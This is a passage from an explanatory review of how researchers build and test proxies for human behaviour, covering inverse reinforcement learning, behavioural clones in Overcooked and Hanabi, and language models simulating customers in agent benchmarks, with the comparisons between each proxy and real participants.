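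*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the most common assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. These include that people always act optimally, that their choices follow the logit formula applied to the long-run value of each action, and that they maximise their reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Most applications also assume that people are neutral towards risk and discount the future at a constant rate, although behavioural research contradicts both. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which unrealistic assumptions led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more realistic assumptions reduced those errors.

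### Adding loss aversion

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is a more realistic account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge an outcome x as a gain or loss relative to a reference point r, such as what they usually earn. With the usual parameters, its value is

(x − r)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (r − x)^0.88 for a loss.

In prospect theory, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Under its standard formulas, a gain of 10 counts as 7.6 and a loss of 10 as −17.1. People also misjudge probabilities, so a 1% chance of a gain counts as 5.5%, while a 90% chance counts as only 71%.

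Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, paired ordinary Q-learning agents with simulated "humans" that had these preferences, and used no real people. A "learning human" estimates payoffs by Q-learning, then applies prospect theory to choose an action. An "aware human" knows all the payoffs and picks the action that would be best if its opponent gave the best reply. The pairs played seven two-player games for 50,000 rounds each, with several kinds of reference point.

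The researchers measured how often prospect theory changed a learning human's choice. The highest rates depended strongly on the game:

| Game | Choices changed by prospect theory |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Almost none |
| Stag hunt | About 0.4% |
| Chicken, with memory of past rounds | Over 7% |
| Matching pennies, with memory of past rounds | Almost 10% |
| Ochs' game, without memory | Nearly 50% |

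In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player always gives a higher payoff, so nearly all pairs ended in mutual betrayal whatever their preferences. In Ochs' game, one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. One of the two possible matches has a payoff of 4 and the other has a payoff of 1. When a player gains from mixing the two actions, neither action is clearly better, so a small change in how the player values outcomes can change its choice.

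The stag hunt shows why it's hard to attribute results to preferences. Each player earns 3 if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Hunting hares is safer, but earns each player only 1 if both do it. Without memory, pairs of ordinary agents settled on hares, while pairs of one ordinary agent and one learning human hunted stags with two of the three reference points. But prospect theory changed almost none of the learning humans' choices in this game. The difference may arise because the learning humans kept track of what their opponent did and the ordinary agents didn't. A fairer comparison would use agents that learn in the same way and differ only in their preferences.

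Prospect theory can't explain the aware humans' behaviour either. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Two aware humans never swerved and lost 10 in every round, because each expected the other to give way. Each therefore compared a sure payoff of 1 with a sure payoff of −1. Loss aversion changes the size of those utilities but not their order, so anyone who prefers more to less would still choose 1. Real people would probably swerve after the first crash or two.

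Waldner and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either the simulated humans or the ordinary agents. They present the model as an early framework and don't claim it predicts what people will do. Giving a proxy realistic preferences may achieve little if it learns or plans in ways people don't.

### Different goals behind the same choices

A person who keeps charging 4 in Werner's game may be a patient profit-seeker. But someone who ignores the future would also keep charging 4 if they cared enough about the other seller's profit. If w is the weight they give to that profit, they prefer charging 4 when 120 + 120w is greater than 180, which is true when w is above 0.5.

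Both explanations fit the recorded prices perfectly. Suppose the software company releases a version that doesn't punish undercutting. The profit-seeker will start charging 3, and the generous person will stay at 4. An evaluator could build a proxy from each explanation and get different predictions for the new version.

It's also hard to tell preferences from mistakes. Alternating between 3 and 1, which costs a person 15 a round and the other seller 105, could be a mistake. It is also the better choice for someone who subtracts w times the other seller's profit from their own, if w is above 1/7. Impatience would also explain it, if the discount factor δ is below 2/3.

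In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. They prove that, for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. For example, a seller who makes a large profit could be trying to make money and succeeding, or trying to lose money and consistently failing.

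More observations don't solve this, because the proof applies even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because a person with the opposite goal who always chooses the worst action for it is about as simple to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need some assumptions about people that observation can't supply. Low regret and logit noise are two such assumptions. They rule out the seller who is trying to lose money, but they may also lead researchers to misread real mistakes as preferences, as happened with the low-value bidders.

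If researchers assume that people pursue their goals fairly competently, more varied data can reduce the remaining ambiguity. For example, removing the punishment from the pricing game would distinguish the patient sellers from the generous ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that observing less skilled people alongside an expert can also narrow the possible goals considerably, although the method needs at least one person who acts optimally.

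### Predicting how people adapt to AI agents

In the Tokyo road experiment, people took the recommended road much more often when most players were agents, although they presumably wanted short trips in every room. A proxy designed to seek short trips and learn from experience could start taking the recommended road more often too, even if its designers had fitted it only to the all-human rooms.

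Some evidence suggests that inferring people's values helps predict their choices when conditions change. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) compared ways of predicting advertisers' bids on a large search engine. A method that inferred values by assuming advertisers had low regret did about as well as leading machine-learning methods when conditions stayed the same, and significantly better when they differed between the training and test periods. It also outperformed methods that assume equilibrium. But the study covers changes in auction conditions, which may be easier to predict than people's reactions to a new kind of competitor.

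The arrival of AI agents may also change what people value. Karpus and co-authors found that people can be less willing to return a machine's cooperation than a human's. In the pricing game, someone who gives a human rival's profit a weight of 0.6 will keep charging 4. If the same person gives a machine's profit a weight of only 0.2 and ignores the future, they will undercut the machine. Researchers could estimate only the weight on a human rival's profit from data on all-human markets.

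*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) notes that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour, while more recent ones allow it to change. A method that updates its estimates could eventually learn the lower weight, but only after people had started dealing with the machine.

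## Models of human play, tested against real players

The most direct way to build a human proxy is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation, without requiring a theory of what people want. A researcher records people playing a game, describes each moment as a list of numbers such as the players' positions, and trains a neural network to give a high probability to whatever the person did next. In a test, the network chooses actions according to the probabilities it predicts.

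A clone that predicts recorded actions well can still play badly, because its mistakes tend to build up over long games. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do. In a game of 400 steps, it has only about a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of never doing so. After such a mistake, it may be in a situation that the recordings don't include, where its predictions are little better than guesses, so it makes more mistakes.

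### Why self-play is safe in some games

Agents trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go without playing against people during training. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that self-play works in such games because they are competitive.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the agent's payoff when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y, so the opponent's payoff is −u(x, y). At a Nash equilibrium (x\*, y\*), the opponent can't gain by switching alone, which means that no other strategy can push the agent's payoff lower:

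u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every y.

An agent that has learned x\* by playing copies of itself will therefore get at least its equilibrium payoff against anybody, including a person who plays differently from the copies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random breaks even on average against any opponent.

In a cooperative game where both players receive the same payoff u, the equilibrium condition gives the opposite inequality:

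u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) for every y.

In this case, an unfamiliar partner can lower the agent's score but can't raise it above what the agent gets with a copy of itself. On the narrow road, an agent that keeps left scores 1 with its copy and 0 with a person who keeps right.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate both cases with an agent that moves first and expects the other player to respond perfectly. In the competitive version, the agent takes the branch where it expects a payoff of 3, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, it takes the branch where it expects 8, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1.

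The guarantee covers only agents that have reached an equilibrium, and self-play can fail to reach one, cycling through strategies that each beat the last. It also fails with three or more players, even if their payoffs add up to zero, because one rival's mistake may benefit another rival instead of the agent. Most of the markets and roads in the earlier sections have more than two participants, and their payoffs don't add up to zero.

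### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. The researchers used five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What the cooks have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small space without colliding |
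| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work, because each cook is better placed for different tasks |
| Coordination Ring | Getting past each other on a ring-shaped path |
| Forced Coordination | Handing over items, because neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter, which is quicker than carrying them around it |

The researchers recorded people playing with each other, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and split these into two halves. They trained a clone on each half, using one as a practice partner for an agent and the other as the human proxy for testing. The agent learned by trial and error what scored well with its practice partner, usually after some self-play.

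Agents trained only by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a clone that just imitated people. Some loss was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker cook than a trained agent. To measure how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the test proxy. Together they scored less than two self-play agents, but far more than a self-play agent with the proxy, so the proxy's lack of skill explains only part of the loss. The agent that had practised with the first clone came much closer to that score than the self-play agents did.

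Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, with each person paired with only one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant but smaller than in the tests with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people could learn to keep clear. The proxy couldn't learn during a game, so tests with it underestimated how well the self-play agents would do with people.

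The researchers excluded 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or didn't cooperate. Many of the uncooperative players had mainly watched the agent or blocked its path, perhaps to see how it would react. With these games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them gives a cleaner measure of teamwork, but some people will also test an agent's limits outside the laboratory, and a clone trained on games between cooperative people won't reproduce that behavior.

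### Practising with many partners

An agent that trains with a single clone encounters only one style of play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people playing in Coordination Ring followed several different conventions.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) created varied training partners without recordings of human play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved each agent at three levels of skill: untrained, half as good as it would become, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 versions. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play.

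With a human proxy, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. Using more than 32 agents hardly helped. In a study with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games, Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than self-play or training with a clone (p < 0.001 for both). People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

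Variety in skill and conventions doesn't cover everything people might want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with tomatoes as well as onions. When a person tried to make tomato soup, a Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model that generates new partners for an agent to practise with. One part compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved, and another predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers produces a new partner, possibly with a style between two recorded ones. They could also centre the draws on the styles of real people, so that the agent practised mostly with human-like partners.

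They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with tomatoes. The table gives the average scores of six of them:

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Version with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from that population | 58 | 65 |
| Population trained to be more varied | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from the more varied population | 81 | 88 |
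| One clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Generated partners, centred on human play | 91 | 93 |

Fictitious Co-Play came last of these six in both kitchens, and the clone-trained agent, which it had beaten in 2021, scored at least twice as much. The implementations differed, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the practice clone on half of that data, whereas Liang and colleagues had 15 recorded games for Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues also built the Fictitious Co-Play population from eight agents instead of 32. In the earlier study, the same reduction had lowered the score with the proxy only from 10.6 to 9.1, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal on its own. Because the studies differ in so many ways, neither settles whether human data is necessary, but the best agent in the later one used it.

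### Learning the proxy instead of the person

An agent trained with a clone learns whatever works with that clone, including its quirks. If the evaluator's proxy for human players is another clone, built the same way from similar recordings, it probably has many of the same quirks. The agent will then score well for reasons unrelated to how well it plays with people.

In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues found that a proxy trained on separate recordings concealed a large difference between two agents. Their human-centred agent did no better than the clone-trained agent with the proxy, but with real people it scored 91 against the clone-trained agent's 54. They had expected the proxy to favour clone-trained agents and relied on the human study to compare the two. In the version with tomatoes, the clone-trained agent was only 8 points behind with people, which could be due to chance (p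 = 0.43), so there may have been no difference for the proxy to conceal.

Testing on separate recordings, the usual protection against overfitting, checks only whether the agent can handle another clone here. For example, both of Carroll and colleagues' clones had a rule that made them act at random after standing in one place for three steps. An agent could learn to block a clone's path and wait for it to move away. That agent would pass a test with either clone but get stuck with a person who was waiting for it to move.

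An agent can also rely too heavily on one clone. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its best moves by predicting its partner's actions. It did well when it predicted from an exact copy of the test proxy. When it used the practice clone instead, the pair often got stuck in loops and scored far lower, even though both clones came from the same set of recordings. The players in this test always chose their most likely action, which made loops harder to escape.

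### A restricted proxy for Hanabi

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better proxy for human players and to keep developers from training on it. Their test uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards to play. The maximum score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

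Players need conventions to get more out of a hint than its literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned together to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. With such private codes, AI agents can average 24.61 points when they play with copies of themselves.

The proxies began as clones, trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The clones were fragile, and in groups of three they scored 0 in about 70% of games. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The training minimises

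(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × D,

where the game loss falls as the agent learns to score more, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. D measures how far the new agent's probabilities are from the original clone's:

D = Σ p(clone) × ln[p(clone)/p(new agent)], added up over the possible actions.

Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time in some situation and plays a card 20% of the time. If the new agent does each half the time, D is 0.19. If it reverses the clone's percentages, D is 0.83. The agent can therefore correct mistakes that lose games, but it incurs a large penalty if it invents a code of its own.

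Bakhtin and co-authors had used the same idea in 2022 for agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete but also need allies. Dizdarević and colleagues cite that work as one of several studies in which agents kept close to human play were more compatible with people's conventions.

| | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which clones scored 0 | 11 to 18% | 66 to 76% |
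| Games in which finished proxies scored 0 | 0.1% or less | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| Finished proxies' average score | 22.6 to 23.0 | 20.9 to 21.2 |

### Checking that the proxy is human-like

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the finished proxies with people in three ways. First, they paired the proxies with the original clones. These teams usually did very well or failed completely, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions and that the clones were still fragile.

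Next, the proxies predicted moves from human games that the clones had not trained on. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' first choice did. The person's move was among these proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' first choice matched only 43 to 44% of the time. Several moves can be sensible in the same position, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

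In the two-player recordings, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when one was available, and the proxies did so on 45 to 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

All three checks use recordings of people playing with other people, or clones built from such recordings. They don't show what happens when a person plays with the proxy, which Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would require. The recorded players also all followed one family of conventions, so the proxies may be poor substitutes for people who learned different ones.

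The proxies can respond to a partner within a game because their choices depend on everything that has happened so far in that game. But their training is over, so they can't get used to an agent over many games as a person would.

### Why developers can't download it

If developers had the proxies, they could train an agent directly with them and top the ranking without learning anything about people. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep the proxies on their own server. A team has to register its experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games. The researchers have published only 3,079 of the human games for training, partly to encourage methods that need little human data, and have kept the rest private.

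| Agent | Average with two-player proxies | Average with three-player proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.0 | – |
| Trained with a clone, published games only | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone of the published games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Trained with a clone, all games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

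The best two-player agent under the challenge's rules used off-belief learning, a method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi, ranked first in the three-player setting. However, it played only 100 games, and off-belief learning wasn't available for three players.

Restricting access reduces the circularity but can't remove it. The agent in the last row practised with a clone trained on the complete recordings, which were also used to build the proxies. In two-player games it scored 22.6, almost as much as the proxies, compared with 19.4 when its clone was trained on the published games. The agent may have learned more about people from the extra data, more about these particular proxies, or both. Only games with people could separate these explanations.

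### When the proxy picks the wrong agent

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, which the AAAI conference published in 2026, tested four Overcooked agents with copies of themselves, with a human proxy and with 36 students. All four had practised with varied populations of partners. FCP is Fictitious Co-Play, and the other names are also abbreviations of training methods. The table gives average scores:

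| Agent | Counter Circuit: copy | Proxy | People | Forced Coordination: copy | Proxy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 60 | 100 | 23 | 80 | 120 | 35 |

Every agent scored less with people than with the proxy, usually less than half as much. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the proxy underestimated how well self-play agents would do with people, so evaluators can't correct for proxies by always adjusting scores in the same direction. Differences in playing speed or game length could explain part of the drop here, but they would less easily explain the change in ranking. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with the proxy and third with people, while COLE went from joint last to first. With so few participants, chance may have affected the order.

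Several of these agents also did better with the proxy than with a copy of themselves, although a copy should be the best possible partner at an equilibrium. They had trained with other partners, so two copies would not necessarily play well together.

Biswas and colleagues also measured how much the partners relied on each other. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and creates. A cook depends on their partner if the cook's action requires a condition the partner created, such as an onion being on the counter. A handover counts as constructive only if the item contributes to the goal rather than just going back and forth.

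In Forced Coordination, where handovers are unavoidable, teams with people averaged 7 to 12 constructive handovers per game, and teams that made more of them scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit, where each cook can work alone, they averaged only 1 to 2, and the correlation was 0.19, so a good score there is weak evidence of whether an agent works with its partner. The proxy was misleading on this measure too, as COLE averaged 7.5 constructive handovers with the proxy in Counter Circuit and 1.9 with people.

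The agents failed to take up 70 to 98% of the handovers that people started in Counter Circuit, compared with 37 to 41% in Forced Coordination. These figures may overstate how often the agents ignored an offer, because placing an onion on the counter counts as starting a handover even if the person only wanted free hands. A test with a scripted cook avoids this problem because the cook's strategy was to pass onions. FCP and HSP never took up the cook's handovers, and the other two agents failed to take up at least three-quarters of them.

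In preliminary experiments, rewarding constructive handovers during training increased them without reducing the agents' scores. The researchers have not reported whether people find the resulting agents easier to work with.

### A pedestrian, a car and three kinds of test

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people controlled a pedestrian or a car in 3,456 short encounters at a crossing. Unlike the cooks, who share a score, these players each wanted to go first. Each player started with 50 points, lost some by changing speed, and gained 50 by crossing first. In a collision, the driver ended up with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

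Three features distinguished the smoothest encounters: it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other gave way, and the player with the advantage, for example the closer or faster one, usually went first. To measure the first feature, the researchers trained a network to predict the chances of the pedestrian going first, the car going first and a collision, then calculated the entropy of those chances, −Σ p log₂ p. Three equally likely outcomes give 1.58, while chances of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.57. Entropy fell quickly in good encounters.

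They turned the three features into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to steer in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is much like behavioural cloning, with a language model in place of the person. Twenty-four new people played 72 games each against four such networks, without knowing that they were playing against AI. The table gives the combined score of both players, with the average for two people set to 100:

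| Instructions to the language model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | About 37 |
| Predict the other player's intention first | 95 |
| Avoiding a collision matters more than going first | 128 |
| The three features of good encounters | 143 |

The agent with all three features did better than pairs of people, and its human partners scored more with it than with any other agent. But just telling the model to put safety first produced most of the improvement over giving it only the rules. The human pairs also came from an earlier experiment with different participants, so the comparison with them is less direct than the comparisons between agents.

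Yang and colleagues also removed the features one at a time, but only in tests without live participants. In one test, the language model took over one side of a recorded encounter for two seconds while the other side replayed what a person had done. Telling the model to consider who had the advantage made little difference in this test. The instruction mattered far more when a network played against its own copy, because two identical agents need some difference between their positions to decide who gives way. An evaluator who used only replays could therefore have dropped the instruction as useless. Testing only against copies might lead an evaluator to overestimate its value with people, who already differ from the agent.

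The researchers also trained four agents to imitate the recorded players. One was trained only on the best encounters and did worse than those also trained on bad ones, presumably because it had no examples of how to recover from a poor start. None matched the agent with the three instructions, and Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the norms behind human coordination. However, the imitators played only against other AI agents. The ranking of Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents changed when people replaced the proxy, and the imitators' ranking might also change if they played with people.

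## Language models used as stand-ins for people

A language model can already hold a conversation and follow instructions, so it needs only a written prompt to simulate a user, whereas a behavioural clone needs recordings of people doing the task. Developers who test customer-service agents therefore often use a second language model to play the customer.

### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. An agent works for a fictional shop or airline, with a rulebook and tools for reading and changing the company's records. In the original version, GPT-4 played the customer.

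One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent learns this only if it comes up in the conversation. Her persona is sad, in debt and terse. The conversation ends when the model playing her writes a stop marker.

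The agent never sees Mei's instructions, and the model playing her never sees the agent use its tools. At the end, a program checks whether the shop's records match the one correct result. Here, the water bottle should be the only return, with no other changes to the records, and the agent should have mentioned the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

This scoring works only if every task has a single correct result. If Mei's instructions didn't specify a payment method, the model might pick a credit card in one run and PayPal in the next. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The simulated customers therefore have fixed preferences, whereas real customers often don't know what they want.

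A simulated customer can also repeat a request without remembering the previous attempt. Yao and colleagues use this to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds k times in a row. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. By this estimate, an agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs has a 20% chance (9/45) of succeeding eight times in a row. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% eight times out of eight.

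Newer benchmarks use the same design. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs without human involvement, using a simulated customer with preset goals. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares twelve benchmarks, including itself, and lists only three that simulate users' emotions.

### Real customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether it matters which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models:

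| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent was the same in every row, so a company that changed its simulated customer between two tests could mistake a 9-percentage-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks. The tasks came from six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

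The simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. The average gap between simulated and human results across all six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

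The way the researchers sorted the tasks explains part of the first error. An estimate of 0% can't be too high, and five runs are a small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). This doesn't explain the error on the moderately difficult tasks, but each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

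The fit also depended on how people speak. The American sample consisted of white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
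| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The simulated success rate averages 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from levels between 0% and 100%. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded at almost exactly the same rate, although the results at individual levels differ by 11.7 points on average. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have missed these errors because they cancel out.

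Even the overall rate was wrong for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between this dialect and Standard American English remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 members, so its figures are less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

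Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures from each group. In the simulated conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of failures and the user alone in 40%, compared with about 24% and 62% in the human conversations. A developer who relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's own mistakes and neglect how it handles customers who misunderstand or omit something. However, some of the human errors may come from role-playing, since a person paid to pretend they want a refund may forget a detail that a real customer would remember.

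### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 Americans to play the customers in all 165 of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same roles. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one, and lower with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Those four models didn't behave more like people overall, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

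One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, a person typed only a name and postcode, and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, and finished in three. The same differences appear across all the tasks:

| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
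| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted words and phrases automatically, so these figures are approximate. For example, they counted "instead" as a different approach even if the customer was only describing an exchange.

Zhou and colleagues score how closely a simulator matches people on one of these measures by doubling the smaller of the two figures, dividing by their sum and multiplying by 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3/(15.3 + 49.0) × 100 = 48. They combine such scores with measures of task success and user ratings in an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not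 reliably better simulators.

A simulator can estimate an agent's success rate well even if it doesn't write like a person. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher overall index than GPT-4o, but its average difference was 17.2 points. An evaluator who only needs a success rate could therefore choose the wrong simulator by relying on the overall index.

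The human sample may also be more cooperative than real customers. GPT-5 checked whether participants had followed their instructions and answered the survey carefully, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If GPT-5 mainly removed difficult customers, the real gap between people and simulators is larger than the study found.

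After each conversation, the people and the simulators completed a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-point scale. Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was also higher, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but it was slightly less likely to rate the task as complete. A company that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much customers like its agent.

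The benchmark's automatic scoring didn't match people's judgement either. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failed had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successful had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither measure is clearly right. A customer can't see the company's records, so they may leave satisfied even though the agent changed the wrong order.

### Changing the prompt

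Zhou and colleagues tried telling a simulator, GPT-5-mini, to act more like a person on 50 tasks. The new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
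| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness moved closer to its human level, but the other three measures moved further from theirs. The average error in the agent's success rate also rose, from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower change. Telling simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups the simulation had fitted worst. Without human data, a developer couldn't have known which of these changes would help.

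### Groups of models and groups of people

*Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* studies how stand-ins behave as a group, which a conversation with one customer can't show. It uses the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which players invent a story together. The researchers measured creativity and group cohesion in the text of 985 human games. They then had language models play seven games with the same characters, opening situation and order of turns as particular human games. The simulated games had five to seven players and lasted 69 to 502 turns.

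The groups of models were less creative and more cohesive than the human groups, and giving the models simple personas did not remove the difference. The result is preliminary because there were only seven simulated games, although the human sample was large. Similarly, in the story chains, AI-only groups produced less varied stories than people did.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares markets of GPT-5.1 agents with an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. In these markets, the seller is an expert who knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, as a mechanic or doctor does.

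Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a small or a large problem with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10. A minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves either. Each expert announces a price for each treatment. A customer can pick an expert or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. An expert can cheat by providing too little or too much treatment, or by charging for a major treatment after providing a minor one.

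Suppose customers can verify which treatment they received, so that overcharging is impossible. A self-interested expert will then sell whichever treatment has the higher profit margin:

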